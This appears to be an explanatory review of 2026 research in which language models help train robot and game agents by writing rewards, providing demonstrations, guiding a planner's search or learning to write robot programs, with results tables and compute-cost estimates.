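Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. The figure seems to include ties, since they describe the rewards as better or on a par in all nine tasks of one set and 15 of 20 in the other, which is 24 of 29. It is still an impressive result for a 2023 model. Eureka wrote the detailed rewards that make learning practical, but it chose among them using a measure of success that a person had written, so people still had to define the task.

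Later systems have kept this method's compute-intensive training. *RF-Agent* (2026) searches a tree of possible rewards, and *MLREF* (2026) reuses parts of earlier ones. In *MLREF*'s comparison, Eureka and RF-Agent could each use up to 80 training runs per search. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) limits a version of Eureka with GPT-6 Astra to two rounds of two candidates, so that it gets no more training than the method it competes with. Searching over several rewards probably matters, because the models in Anthropic's July tests had little time to get a whole training run right and mostly did worse by training a specialist than by writing a program.

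The most substantial change is that the language model watches videos of the trained policy to learn what went wrong. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. With Eureka's method, the humanoid threw the package. This failure wasn't visible in the training statistics, because a thrown package also reaches the target. In Lee and colleagues' system, GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks, watches videos of each trained policy, scores every subtask from 0 to 1 and describes the failures before revising the reward. The humanoid trained with this system pushed the package as instructed.

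On four humanoid tasks, both methods succeeded about equally often by the benchmark's own test, but Lee and colleagues' policies followed the instructions better. On 12 tasks with a robot arm, their policies scored 0.95 out of 1 for following instructions. GPT-4.1 based these scores on videos, so one OpenAI model graded behaviour that another had helped to select. The two models may miss the same things, although the difference between throwing and pushing a package is easy to see.

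Their method was also the only one in the comparison that learned to plug in a charger, a kind of task at which prompted models had failed. The policy could practise the last few millimetres millions of times, and GPT-5 only had to judge the results. However, the reward code reads exact positions from the simulator, and success in simulation doesn't establish that the policy would work on a real arm.

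### ZeroHero: copying a large model, then practising

A language model that can already do a task some of the time can provide demonstrations. *ZeroHero* (Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues, 2026) collected a large model's successful runs and trained small networks of 5 to 50 million parameters to imitate them. The small networks started from random weights, so they had no general knowledge of language. After learning to imitate the large model, they practised in the same environment with RL. In some of these training runs, the large model's answers continued to guide the wording of the small networks' responses.

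The main results cover three environments. In WebShop, the agent searches an online shop for a product that fits a request. In Alfworld-Dialogue, it does simulated household tasks but has to ask about missing details, such as where to put an object. Crafter is the survival game from BALROG, with 22 possible achievements.

| Environment | Teacher | Teacher's result | Small agent | Its result after RL |
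|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 70% | 10 million | 67.2% |
| Alfworld-Dialogue | Gemma 4, 26 billion | 67.9% | 5 million | 74.4% |
| Crafter, as text | Qwen3.8, 27 billion | 12 achievements | 5 million | 15.0 achievements |

The household result is the strongest of these because it comes from tasks the agent had not practised, whereas the WebShop figure comes from the training run itself. The WebShop teacher was also a specialist already trained with RL to shop, so this experiment compresses a trained policy into a smaller model rather than replacing earlier task-specific training with general knowledge.

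Reinforcement learning after imitation more than doubled the average score of a separate agent with 12.6 million parameters, which played Crafter from screen images. The agent averaged 8.96 achievements after imitation alone and 18.48 after 50 million decisions of practice. Twenty times as much practice raised its average only to 19.19. In BALROG's November results, GPT-6 Astra averaged 16.90 and Claude Opus 5 averaged 15.00. Those models read a text description and played without this training, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that a tiny specialist can still beat a frontier model at a game the specialist can practise extensively.

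The reward improved the agent's actions but not necessarily its language. After RL without the teacher's guidance, 72% of the text agent's responses in Crafter repeated the label that introduces an action, compared with none before RL. With guidance, 3% did. Guidance also raised success in WebShop from 50.0% to 67.2%, but in Alfworld-Dialogue it lowered success on the tasks used to monitor training from 93.3% to 83.3%.

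### PriorZero: suggestions for a planner

Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *PriorZero*, used a language model to direct another system's search. Their agent learns a world model, a network that predicts what each action will lead to and how much reward will follow. Before each move, a planner tries out sequences of actions inside the world model. Early in training, the world model knows little and may keep sending the agent to useless places. The language model's suggestions are therefore mixed in at the start of the search:

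$$P_{\text{root}}(a)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{WM}}(a)+\alpha\,\pi_{\text{LLM}}(a),\qquad \alpha=0.5.$$

In the text adventure Detective, for instance, the agent had been walking in and out of an empty closet to the north. The world model gave north a probability of 59% and west 24%. The language model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, received the history as input and gave west 95% and north 2%. In the mixture, west has 59.5% and north 30.5%, so the planner searches west first, towards the rest of the house. Later steps of an imagined sequence have no text to give the language model, so the planner uses only the world model's probabilities there.

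The world model keeps training on the game's results, and its estimates of which moves turned out better than expected are used to fine-tune the language model. When Xiong and colleagues left the language model unchanged, its advice helped early on but limited the agent later.

In Detective, prompting the same small model to choose every move gave a low score that did not improve. PriorZero scored much higher and also finished ahead of UniZero, the same planner without a language model. On 18 tasks in BabyAI's grid world, PriorZero averaged 0.82 and UniZero 0.79. On one of them, whose instructions included phrases such as "next to" and "to the left of", PriorZero scored 0.96 and UniZero scored zero. The difference on that task would raise an 18-task average by about 0.05, more than the 0.03 gap, so on the other tasks the language model's suggestions apparently made little difference to the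 final score.

Even after training, PriorZero calls the language model before every move and then runs the planner, so each move takes more computing than prompting the same model would. Training took about 35 hours on four H200 graphics processors for each text adventure. The method gets a higher score from a small model, but Xiong and colleagues didn't compare it with a frontier model that might play well without any training.

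### CaP-RL: practice at writing robot programs

In the robot experiments where language models wrote programs from ready-made commands, Fu and colleagues also trained one of the weaker models. They applied RL to Qwen2.5-Coder, which has 7 billion parameters, and called the method CaP-RL. The model writes a group of programs for the same task, the simulator runs them, and each program's reward $R_i$ counts relative to the others:

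$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Training makes the model more likely to write the better programs in a group and less likely to write the worse ones. If all the programs in a group get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them, so the method works only if the model sometimes writes a better program than it usually does.

| Task | Before RL | After RL | Experts' program |
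|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, simulated | 25% | 80% | 93% |
| Stack two cubes, simulated | 4% | 44% | 73% |
| Wipe up a spill, simulated | 30% | 93% | 100% |
| Lift a cube, real arm | 24% | 84% | 92% |
| Stack two cubes, real arm | 12% | 76% | 84% |

Before training, a typical program for stacking moved the gripper above the green cube and opened it without having picked up the red one. After 50 rounds of training, the model's program grasped the red cube first and calculated the height from the measured sizes of both cubes instead of assuming five centimetres.

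Training used exact object positions from the simulator, so that a correct program wouldn't fail because of a vision error. The tests used ordinary perception. The skill carried over to the real arm because the model writes programs with the same commands there as in the simulator. With 25 attempts per task on the real arm, the true success rate behind the 84% could plausibly be between about 65% and 94%, but the improvement is far too large to be chance. The trained model also handled variants such as putting a tennis ball on a cube.

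The policy is still a 7-billion-parameter language model, so writing a program of a given length takes as much compute and time as before. But the model needs an average of four attempts for each cube it lifts at a 25% success rate, and 1.25 at 80%. Fu and colleagues' untrained system, CaP-Agent0, gets its reliability by sending nine queries to larger models at every turn and merging the answers. CaP-RL gets much of its reliability from training, which is done only once.

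### When the training pays for itself

The small agents in ZeroHero save the most memory and computation at run time. At two bytes per parameter, a network with 5 million parameters takes up about 10 megabytes, compared with 54 gigabytes for the 27-billion-parameter teacher. Producing a token requires roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so the small agent needs about 5,400 times less arithmetic for a response of the same length. The saving is smaller in practice because small networks use graphics processors less efficiently. Still, the agent could run on a phone or a robot without an internet connection.

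Training it also takes less computation than 50 million decisions might suggest. The text agent for Crafter began with 20,949 of the teacher's decisions, from 96 worlds. Its own practice took about as much arithmetic as 9,300 decisions by the teacher, or around 40 games. Including the arithmetic for learning from that practice would multiply this figure several times. On this rough estimate, using the agent instead of the teacher saves enough computation within a few hundred games to make up for the training, and the agent plays better.

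The calculation works because Crafter is a fast simulation. A physical robot making one decision per second would need 19 months to make 50 million decisions. Lee and colleagues' search requires even more steps, with 50 million simulated steps for each of 20 candidate rewards, or a billion per arm task. For a task that needs doing only once, such as plugging in a charger, asking a person would be more practical.

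*Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) describes a method that uses fewer resources, in which a language model rewrites a robot's control program after each trial. Each call to the model leads to one attempt, whereas in Eureka each call leads to thousands of updates to a network. The robot adapts faster this way, but its peak performance is lower on tasks that benefit from long practice. *Weights or Skills?* (2026) points out that a reward search produces network weights, while this kind of rewriting produces a control program that people can read and reuse.

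### What people still have to provide

Language models can now do much of the work of human demonstrators, but only on tasks they can already perform. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, collecting 1,000 good runs takes about 10,000 attempts, and if it never succeeds, there are no good runs to copy. A model can supply rewards without being able to do the task itself. GPT-5 could help train a policy to plug in a charger because it could recognise a better attempt, though PaliGemma's 15% shows that recognition can fail too.

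All of these methods still required a policy to practise in an environment, usually a simulated one that people had built, and an RL algorithm to improve its behaviour based on the results. Most also depended on a success signal that someone had programmed. ZeroHero used one to select the teacher's runs, PriorZero learned from the game's score, and CaP-RL rewarded programs that worked.

Lee and colleagues went furthest in replacing this signal, because they used GPT-5's judgment of the videos to decide which reward to keep. That removes the last piece of code specific to the task's goal, but it makes the judge's mistakes more serious. If the judge can't tell a gentle push from a careful-looking throw, RL will exploit that just as it exploits a badly written reward, and the benchmark's own test would count either one as a delivered package.
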